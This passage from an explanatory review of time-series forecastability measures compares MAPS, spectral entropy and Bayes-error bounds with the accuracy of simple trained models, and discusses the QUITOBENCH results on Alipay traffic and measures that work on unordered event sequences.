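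On six simulated systems, MAPS, which needs no training, had a correlation of 0.963 with the true predictability, measured as the share of future variation that the past explains. The accuracy of ridge regression, a simple trained linear model, had a slightly lower correlation of 0.924.

On real data, Shu and Lampos compared MAPS with the accuracy of a neural network. The average correlation was 0.961 for weather and 0.827 for influenza-like illness. These figures come from comparing different forecast horizons and lengths of history within each location. Forecasts generally get worse further ahead, so a score that fell with the horizon might also correlate strongly with accuracy.

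Comparing 20 weather locations at the same horizon and length of history better tests whether MAPS can identify difficult series. MAPS had correlations of 0.80 to 0.98, but an older measure based on spectral entropy was nearly as good in most settings. At the shortest horizon, epiplexity estimated with ridge regression did better than both.

All the measures failed when the source changed. In one test, the neural network learned from one location's weather and then forecast another's. The MAPS score of the training data had a correlation of only 0.088 with forecast accuracy. Including the test data raised the correlation to 0.684, but a forecaster wouldn't have those data in advance.

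MAPS can also miss rare events that matter. A constant series with occasional large spikes scored 0.97, although the spikes might be the only thing anyone wants to predict.

### Forecastability, trend and seasonality

Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, tested ten forecasting models on 1,290 series of traffic from Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. They labelled each series high or low for trend, seasonality and forecastability. They defined forecastability as one minus the normalised spectral entropy. They chose similar numbers of series for each of the eight combinations so that common types would not dominate the average.

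The mean absolute error was 0.278 for series with high forecastability and 0.505 for those with low forecastability, or 1.81 times as high. Trend and seasonality made less difference. Averaging the published errors for the eight groups equally gives an error about 1.36 times as high for strong trends as for weak ones, and about 1.34 times as high for weak seasonality as for strong.

The benchmark's abstract attributes the 3.64-fold difference in error between the easiest and hardest groups to forecastability. These groups also differ in seasonality, so forecastability can't account for the whole difference. The result is still useful evidence that spectral entropy separates easy series from hard ones, at least for this company's traffic.

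### Events without a numeric order

Places, products and invoice steps have no natural numeric order, so measures that depend on larger and smaller values don't apply directly:

| Measure | Works on unordered event types? |
|---|---|
| Predictive information | yes |
| Nearest-neighbour Bayes error | yes, with a definition of similar histories |
| Permutation entropy | no |
| Forecastability at each horizon | yes |
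| Spectral measures and Lyapunov exponents | only after conversion to numbers |
| MAPS | only after conversion to numbers |

Numbering the event types has the same problem as the item numbers in the recommendation data. A safer conversion uses a separate series for each type, with a 1 when that type occurs and a 0 otherwise. A spectral measure could then detect that an invoice approval happens every fifth step, but it could still miss a rule that depends on a combination of earlier events, such as parity.

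The idea behind MAPS is easier to apply to event sequences than its formula. We can check how often similar histories led to the same next event instead of comparing directions, which is the nearest-neighbour method again. *BER-PEF* applies Bayes-error estimation to records of visited places, so this approach doesn't require numeric values.

### Would a few simple models be better?

The practical alternative is to train a few simple models and report the best score. For event sequences, one model could predict that the last event will repeat, and another could look up which event most often followed the last one or two. On business logs, building such a lookup table took seconds. The score is an accuracy, which is the quantity we care about, and apart from luck, the accuracy ceiling can't be below it. A MAPS score or spectral score of 0.3, by contrast, doesn't correspond to any particular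 accuracy.

Measures computed without training aren't always faster, either. Comparing every window with every other takes four times as long when the number of windows doubles. Spectral scores are much faster to compute, so they could help a retailer sort a million sales series before deciding where to focus its effort. The retailer would first need to train models on a sample of those series and check that the scores predict the models' errors better than a simple forecast does. Apart from the comparison between MAPS and ridge regression, there is little evidence on whether they do.

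If simple models reach 60% accuracy, their score can't show whether a better model could reach 90%. A Bayes-error bound might, if there are enough similar histories. Measuring information at each horizon can show which forecasts are worth attempting, and difficulty scores can help compare models by separating easy test cases from hard ones. For example, Feng and colleagues found that a linear model could be the best on highly predictable stretches of a series even though a neural network did better on the difficult ones.
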